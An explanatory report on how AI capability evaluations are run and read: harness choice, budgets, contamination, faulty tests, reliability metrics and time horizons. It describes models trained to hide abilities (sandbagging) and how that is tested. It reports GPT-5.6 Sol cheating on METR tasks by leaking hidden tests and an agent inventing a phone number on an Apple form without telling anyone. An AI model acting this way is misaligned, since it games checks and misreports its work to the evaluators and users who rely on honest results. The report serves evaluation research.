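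The harnesses differed in what information the model retained. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retained only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also retained its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories ("compaction") so that Astra could keep using its earlier work.

OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters and discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest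 in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The dollar figures are the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
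| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The choice of harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The effort setting mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, where low effort unexpectedly did worse than none, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points, and cost less. Better elicitation can evidently make a system cheaper to run, though building the harness has an upfront cost.

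Anyone comparing Astra with other companies' models should use 62.7%, because every model gets the Standard harness. Anyone asking what Astra can do with the memory features its maker designed for it should use 99.9%. The 99.9% figure is probably also more relevant to customers of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, since OpenAI says both products keep reasoning and use compaction. A firm that builds its own simple harness may get something closer to 62.7%. Scores from different harnesses should not be compared with each other. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely spread comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap is still enormous, at 62.7% against 7.8%.

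Neither harness let Astra write and run programs. ARC Prize also tried one that did, PRO-LONG, and Astra used it to build map readers and route planners for each game. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### One model, two budgets

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems, some trivial and some central to their fields. AI systems have solved several of them since 2025, but usually nobody disclosed how many problems the systems had tried or how much the attempts cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, to choose the hardest and most interesting ones still open, and he picked 68. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

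Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with the same harness, no human help, and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts using only Astra, with larger budgets and varying harnesses. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the problems at least once. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

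The score of 2 is the one to use for comparing models. A buyer can also use it to estimate what $300 a problem will get her, which is about a 3% success rate, or some $10,000 per solution. The score of 5 is useful to a mathematician who wants to know whether any of these problems is within Astra's reach. It isn't evidence that Astra beats the other models by five to nil, because they never got the extra attempts. Astra might well solve more than five with more attempts, since it solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. But Epoch AI tried 56 of the remaining problems between two and five times each, 172 attempts in all, without solving any.

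A mistake in the benchmark run reveals the effect of the budget in more detail. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI tracked Astra's spending using an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have ended at $300 ran to $545 or more. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding one solution that had cost $405. Readers can use their cost figures to calculate how many problems the same run would have solved under other limits.

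| Limit per problem | Problems solved, of 68 |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $250 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 3 |

With a limit of $200, Astra would have scored zero like the rest. The table is approximate, because a model plans its work around the budget it is shown, and Astra's display showed about half of what it had spent.

Requiring proofs in Lean is an incidental obstacle when the claim is that a model can solve hard open problems, and it may make the score much too low, because a model might find a correct argument and run out of money translating it. The requirement is part of the task only when the claim is that the model can deliver a proof that a machine will accept. The translation can be very long. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked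 a deep result that the prose version could cite.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers don't know the full extent of a model's ability in advance, so they can't tell whether they have elicited all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could see how much of the ability a method had recovered.

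Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore the locked ability in full. More surprisingly, training a model on one locked task could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. When the researchers had no good examples and could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, also often worked, but less reliably. This lower reliability matters for the strongest systems, because nobody can write good examples of a task that a model does better than any person.

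Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), made hidden abilities harder to recover by adding models trained with "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both the new models and the ordinary password-locked ones, but steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever the tester has the access to do it.

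These experiments test the methods on abilities that researchers hid on purpose. A model may fail in ordinary use for less clear-cut reasons, and a model that chose to hide an ability might resist differently. Still, these experiments are the closest the field has to tests with a known answer, and METR suggests that testers try their whole procedure on a password-locked model before trusting it. Researchers are still working on test models that are harder to unlock, as in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

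### Why failure is weak evidence

If Astra produces a proof that the checker accepts, it can prove that theorem under at least some conditions, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure is evidence only about the conditions the testers tried, and how much they learn from it depends on how good their elicitation is.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability and that it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that her procedure would bring the ability out if it were there, and assume that the procedure never produces a false success. If the system fails, the probability that it has the ability anyway is

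(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has an ability, then tries and fails to elicit it. If she used a quick prompt that would reveal the ability three times in ten, her estimate should fall only to 41%. If she used a procedure that would reveal it nine times in ten, her estimate should fall to 9%. Most testers have little idea how often their procedure would reveal an ability that is present. A tester who had recovered nine out of ten hidden abilities from password-locked models could guess 90%, but that would be too high if real obstacles are harder to remove than ones added deliberately.

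The Erdős problems also show how quickly a conclusion drawn from failure can go out of date. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than two months after the first results. Many of the solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The four models' zero scores at $300 were therefore a poor guide to how long the problems would stay unsolved, but the list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show that those models could have done better.

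### Plotting performance against effort

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), by a team at AISI, points out that a single pass rate doesn't show how much the score would rise with more effort. Testers can fix this by publishing several scores, each with the effort it took, on a graph with effort on the horizontal axis (dollars, attempts or engineers' hours, usually doubling at each step) and the score on the vertical axis.

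Suppose the reconciliation system gets 31 accounts right with one attempt each, 37 with two, 42 with four, 45 with eight and 46 with sixteen. The successive doublings add 6, 5, 3 and 1 accounts. For an office that will pay for only one attempt per account, the relevant score is 31. A buyer with more money would gain little by going beyond eight. If the last doubling had added three accounts instead of one, it would be more accurate to report the top score as "at least 48", because the score would still have been rising when the tester stopped.

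A flat curve makes a failure more informative, but only about the kind of effort plotted. In an older example, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and concluded that a hundred more runs would not reveal many more problems GPT-5 could solve. Pooling those runs with others from several models and harnesses, it estimated a ceiling below 70% for the systems of the time. That is decent evidence that more attempts by the same systems would add little, but it is weak evidence about what a new harness or model could do. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, a tester with only the Standard harness would have seen gains shrink to three or four points per step at the top settings, and might have guessed that Astra would level off under 70%. Astra scored over thirty points higher with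 the other harness. So a careful tester draws a separate curve for each harness and treats the highest one as the best found so far.

### What the standards require

The European Union has written elicitation into its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act, defines elicitation as technical work to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". Its *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

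Companies that sign must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability or that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The Code lists the same ways to improve performance as the procedure above, including computing budgets, harnesses, prompts and fine-tuning. It also makes companies responsible for giving testers adequate resources. Testers should have, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but says only that computing budgets should be adequate.

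AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers and deals more with experimental method. Researchers following it set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the practice material, and report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. In a newer best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, notes that tests of AI agents raise extra questions about harness design and refers readers to other sources, including METR, for those questions.

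Outsiders have a harder time telling how well companies follow the Code, because they mostly see what the companies choose to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the Code's requirements. It looked for details such as flexible computing limits in tests of hacking skills, which at least suggest that testers varied the effort.

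For a rater, the Code's most useful requirement is that elicitation match both what relevant misusers could manage and the tools and harness that the company expects in ordinary use. A criminal group with skilled programmers can put far more effort into elicitation than a small accounting office can. AISI likewise uses elicitation to model attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing power. A company that has measured performance across the full range of effort has results for both groups, while one that has measured only its best score has no figure for the accounting office.

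## Checking what a demonstration proves

A system may fail a test only because of weak elicitation, or pass it for reasons other than the ability claimed. If engineers announce that their system reconciled 45 of 50 accounts, a rater has several questions to ask before crediting it with the ability to reconcile accounts.

| Question | Error in the score if the answer is yes | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
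| Did the model see the tasks or answers in training? | Too high | Results on new tasks |
| Did someone pick this run out of many? | Too high as a guide to a typical run | The number of runs, including failures |
| Did people help? | Too high | A record of each intervention and the reason for it |
| Does the scoring rule accept wrong work? | Too high | An expert's check of some successes |
| Does the scoring rule reject right work? | Too low | An expert's check of some failures |
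| Did the system cheat? | Too high | The full record of the run |
| Do the tasks differ from the ability in the claim? | Either | A definition of the ability, and how the testers chose the tasks |

Showing only a successful run misleads viewers even though the run is genuine. Suppose a system can build a working online shop one time in twenty. If its makers let it try 40 times, they have an 87% chance of getting at least one success to film. The film proves that the system can build a shop, but viewers who aren't told about the other attempts will expect it to succeed far more often than it does. Companies can also select among tasks by announcing only the problems their model solved. Epoch AI prevented this by fixing its list of Erdős problems in advance.

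Some human help during a demonstration doesn't affect the result. If an engineer restarts a computer that crashed overnight, the system has still done all of the reconciling, but if she tells it which invoice is missing, she has done the difficult part herself. Many interventions fall between these, so she should write down what she did and why, so that readers can decide how much credit the system deserves.

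### Leaked problems and faulty tests

From August 2024, AI companies widely measured their models' programming ability on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects. The model gets a description of a problem, such as a bug, and the code as it was before the fix. It writes a fix, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI, which assembled the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

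One reason was contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers had leaked into a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, trying to get them to reproduce memorized material. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem description word for word. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's ID. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had been trained on.

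The other reason was faulty tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing a correct fix. In one case the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

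The 59.4% amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, though it is easy to misquote as a share of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the apparent slowdown may reflect models approaching that limit.

Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two biases don't cancel out, because leaked knowledge helps most where a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Two models that program equally well could therefore get different scores because one had seen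 more of the answers.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the difference between bias and noise in an equation:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here *s* is the score, *q* the model's true quality, *ξ* any systematic bias, *ε* random noise, and *B* the benchmark's validity. Contamination adds to *ξ*. It also lowers *B*, because a problem whose answer is known no longer separates good models from bad ones. A tester can average out the noise by running the benchmark more times, but not the bias. For that she needs new problems, or at least separate scores for old and new ones. If 10 of the 50 accounts had been online with their solutions, and the system got all 10 of those right but only 35 of the other 40, the figure to publish would be its score on those 40, 87.5%.

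OpenAI's audit looked only at problems that a model had often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions but likely to miss tests that accept incorrect ones. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both kinds in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Reviewers using AI agents judged 200 of its 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers most often blamed tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

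Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, then the top model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Even sound tests don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### Counting runs in which the system cheated

Sometimes a system gets around tasks and tests that are good enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model can complete with a stated probability, here 50%. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden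 source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, and beyond the range METR considers reliable |

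The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The first two rates put the 50% horizon below 20 hours, and the third puts it above. If the suite has few longer tasks, the data hardly limit how far above. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

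Excluding the cheating runs fits the conditional account of capability from the first section. A model that steals the answer isn't trying to do the task, so the run, like a refusal, is little evidence of what would happen if it did try. But excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Sol may also have cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do, in which case excluding those runs overstates its capability.

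The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for a firm that wants to know how much work Sol would do without cheating, because an employer gains nothing from a stolen test answer. It could still underestimate what Sol could do if something prevented it from cheating. The 270-hour figure is the hardest to defend as a measure of software engineering. Finding the hidden tests takes skill, but a rater should credit it as skill at breaking into systems.

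METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rater should report the instructions along with the number of cheating runs.

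### Full and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim an employee's travel expenses. It reads the company's guide, finds receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and recovers the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. A program scores the final result against checkpoints, an average of 27 per task.

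Testers then report two figures. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a perfect score of 1, and partial accuracy as the average score over all 108 tasks. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the average score on the tasks that the model did not finish.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
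| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

The figures for Opus 5 come from a newer leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 by partial score but well behind by full completion.

People who quote one figure without naming it can cause a lot of confusion. OpenAI reported 72.6% for its newer model GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Set beside the 44.3% for Opus 5, that looks like an enormous lead. But according to Steel.dev, a site that compiles benchmark results, Astra's figure is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so the closer comparison is with 77.7%. Even that comparison is loose, because the tasks and settings differ. (The harness alone can make a large difference, as ARC Prize's tests of Astra showed.)

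Partial credit is useful to researchers because it distinguishes an agent that did nothing from one that missed the last step. Its value to a user depends on how easily she can find what is missing. If the agent gets 25 of 27 items on an expense claim right and flags the other two, she can finish in a few minutes. If it doesn't flag them, she has to check all 27. The agents in the paper were bad at identifying their own errors. They often guessed instead of asking the user, skipped verification, and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Raters should therefore require full completion before claiming that a system "can do expense claims", though they can also report the partial score to indicate how close the failures came.

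XLANG Lab also looked for scoring errors. Two people completed each task, and then several AI agents attempted it. The team searched for loopholes that would let wrong answers pass, and for correct answers that failed because of harmless formatting differences. One task asked for the shortest walking route, but the scoring checked only the points along the way, so a driving route would have passed. Separate safety checks caught another kind of false success, in which an agent did what the user asked but caused harm in the process. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed but included a secret access key that it should have left out.

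### Whether the task stands for the ability

Even if the answers never leaked, the scoring is right and nobody cheated, a score may measure something other than the ability it is claimed to measure. This is the problem of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark makers deal with it. The Oxford-led team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 papers that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

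Of these papers, 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some tasks from data that was easy to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, and only 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

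Convenient data can change what a test measures. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles awkward ones. The answer format can also affect scores, and about a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format that may itself be difficult for models.

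The team turned its findings into eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, isolate it from other skills, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Statistics matter because small samples leave wide uncertainty. For example, a score of 45 out of 50 accounts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

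Bean and colleagues applied the recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals have leaked. They were more cautious about using the same scores to support claims about "reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

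The review counts good and bad practices, so it doesn't show that any particular benchmark gives wrong results. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that appear most often in product announcements. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed.

### Open-world evaluations

One response to these problems is to drop the fixed benchmark and watch a system attempt a real task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluations" for tests that run a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and the testers read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score. The boundary between these evaluations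 and benchmarks is loose, and no single feature determines which side a test falls on.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can err in both directions. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a company to train a model on, which makes scores too high. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail a task when a website requires proof that it's human. Testers can deal with such obstacles by hand for a single task, but not for hundreds.

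For its own first experiment, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and compliance forms, than in the programming. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. The team first did two dry runs that stopped before submission. Setting everything up took about eight hours of human work and $50.

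The team also told the agent they were evaluating it. A model that has been told this may behave better than usual, which would spoil a test of its honesty. The team reasoned that this matters less in a test of capability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it was told about the test.

In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The team running the test intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable because OpenClaw crashed once, the team had to approve the final release, and Apple blocks software from clicking through sensitive steps such as two-factor authentication. The fifth was the agent's fault. It lost track of login details the team had given it and asked for help. When a team member suggested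 reusing them, the agent searched its files, found a stored access key and used it to keep monitoring the review.

When filling in Apple's form, the agent invented a phone number from a range reserved for fiction and told nobody. The team discovered this only when it reviewed the logs, and Apple approved the app anyway. The team suspects that its own instructions contributed, because they said the agent would be marked down for avoidable requests for help. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have visible formatting errors. The agent did get the app published, but these problems make Apple's approval weak evidence that the work was good.

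The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the other $975 or so was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The $1,000 total overstates the cost of making the app by a factor of 40, mostly because of the 5-minute setting.

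From this experiment and a survey of earlier ones, Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for reporting:

- State which ability the test measures and what would follow from a success. Anthropic's agents once built a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. It handled the whole Linux kernel, but its output ran less efficiently than that of an established compiler with its optimisations switched off. Observers disagreed about how impressive this was, partly because it was unclear whether the test concerned long independent work or a compiler worth using.
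- Allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people stepped in.
- Analyse the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions.
- Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd. This might have caught the phone number before it reached Apple.
- Do dry runs first, to find faults in the harness and the scoring.
- Report the cost alongside the result.

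The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Other teams can't reproduce a run exactly, and the internet changes, so next year's agent may find a description online of how this year's agent did the task. Experts need a lot of time to judge the results. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so reviewers will miss things. The tests also can't rank models, because luck may affect the results more than differences in ability do. In the App Store experiment, Apple's reviewers happened to raise no real objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection, which is a difficult part of the job.

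Above all, one success is weak evidence of how an agent usually performs. An agent that could get an app published only one time in five would still have had a 20% chance of producing this result. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they want early warning of what agents may soon do widely, and one genuine success is enough for that purpose. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing, in case people started using agents to flood the App Store with apps. To help a developer decide whether to hand her own submissions to an agent, they recommend that testers who can afford it also run the same task many times and report the success rate for a given budget.

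## Measuring how reliably the system succeeds

Testers who run the same tasks several times can summarise the results in two opposite ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where failed attempts cost little and something can pick out the good one, such as a proof that a computer can check. Pass^k suits work where every attempt reaches somebody, such as a customer-service agent that issues refunds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

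pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

Suppose a system has a 70% chance of success on every task. Its pass@8 is 1 − 0.3^8, or about 99.99%, and its pass^8 is 0.7^8, or about 6%. Its makers could truthfully advertise either figure. Other systems with the same 70% average can have very different results:

| How the successes fall | Average | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
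| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 40% of the time | 70% | 99.2% | 50% |
| 70% of the tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The average doesn't show these differences because it doesn't record which tasks succeeded. If a system reliably does half of a firm's tasks, the firm can look for those tasks and hand them over. This doesn't work if the system has the same 70% chance of success on every task, because then it does none of them reliably.

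The account-reconciling system got 31 of 50 accounts (62%) right when it tried each one once. If it had a 62% chance on every account, it would get only about 5 of the 50 right five times in a row, because 0.62^5 is about 9%. It actually got 20 right five times in a row, so some accounts must be much easier for it than others. The firm should find out what the easy ones have in common.

Real agents show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent (as cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

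Testers should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, instead of raising the overall average success rate to the power k. If the system succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, k) / C(*n*, k). With 7 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 21/45, or 47%. The estimate of pass@2 is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures, 1 − 3/45, or 93%. Testers should also spread the runs out, since Zhao warns that runs launched together may share a fault in the computers they use.

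### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A success rate means little without a measure of how hard the tasks were. METR judges difficulty by how long skilled people take. It times people on each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026, and used an expert's estimate instead.

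The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The constant α sets the overall level of success, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which *p* is 0.8. Both horizons are human times, and the time the AI system spends working is typically several times shorter.

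An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means even odds. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, two doublings separate the horizons, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this pattern, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's original task suite, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its odds fell by only about a third with each doubling, so they took nearly three and a half doublings to fall from 4 to 1 to even. The same curve therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.5 can do half-hour tasks, at about 80% reliability, and the claim that it can do five-hour tasks, at about 50%.

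The 80% figure is also unstable. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, they found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task's length barely predicts whether a model will succeed, so a small change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon a long way. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is in that range.

### Testing a constant failure rate

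Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. Perhaps an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and if agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. The horizon for any success rate *p* would follow from the 50% horizon:

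T(*p*) = T(50%) × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The multiplier is 0.322 for 80% and about 1/70 for 99%. The table compares this prediction with METR's measurements. Its GPT-5 pair is as quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
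| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord reasonably considered the gap between the predicted and measured values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. For Opus 4.5, the predicted task length is more than three times too long. A constant failure rate implies a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, while METR's curve gives 80%.

So a single failure rate per model doesn't describe the whole suite, but each task could still have its own rate. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hard short ones lower success at the short end and the easy long ones raise it at the long end, which flattens the combined curve. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and METR's results for GPT-5 fit it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed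 results on the rest.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a more flexible curve implied that every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow either. On METR's type of curve, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate could produce exactly the same curve. So could tasks whose failure rate rises.

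Repeated runs provide a better test. If every task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, so requiring two successes should halve the 50% horizon. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply that the horizon shrinks less, to between 70% and 76% of its original length. Either failure becomes more likely further into a task, or difficulty for the model grows faster than the time people need. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody can check its assumptions from METR's data. In the newer task suite, the evidence against a constant rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times.

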